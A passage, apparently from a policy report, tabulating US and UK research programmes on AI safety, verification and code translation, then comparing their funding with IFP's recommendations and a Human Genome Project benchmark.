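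| TRACTOR (US) | Translating C into Rust | Research teams paid in advance | $5 million for one of six teams; total unknown | From June 2025; end unknown |
| CLARA (US) | Machine learning combined with logical proof | Research proposals to DARPA | Unknown | From February 2026; end unknown |
| Rutgers-led project (US) | Learning combined with rule-based reasoning | University research award | $7.5 million | Five years |
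| Safeguarded AI (UK) | AI-assisted modelling and formal verification | Research teams paid in advance | £59 million | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Alignment, including interpretability | Grants | £15 million at launch | From July 2025; end unknown |
| AI Verification Consortium (US, proposed) | Checking what AI chips compute | Testbeds, philanthropic prizes and a data centre | Unknown | Not started; official response unknown |

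Funding for Safeguarded AI, the largest sum in the table, averages about £17 million a year. That is small by the standard IFP chose, the Human Genome Project, for which the planning committee recommended $200 million a year in 1988 dollars.

Governments have also mostly ignored IFP's advice on how to pay for research. All the funded programmes in the table pay researchers before anyone knows whether their work will succeed, and none includes a promise to buy the result. Upfront funding probably suits interpretability better than it would suit tamper-resistant enclosures, which an agency could test by hiring people to break into them.
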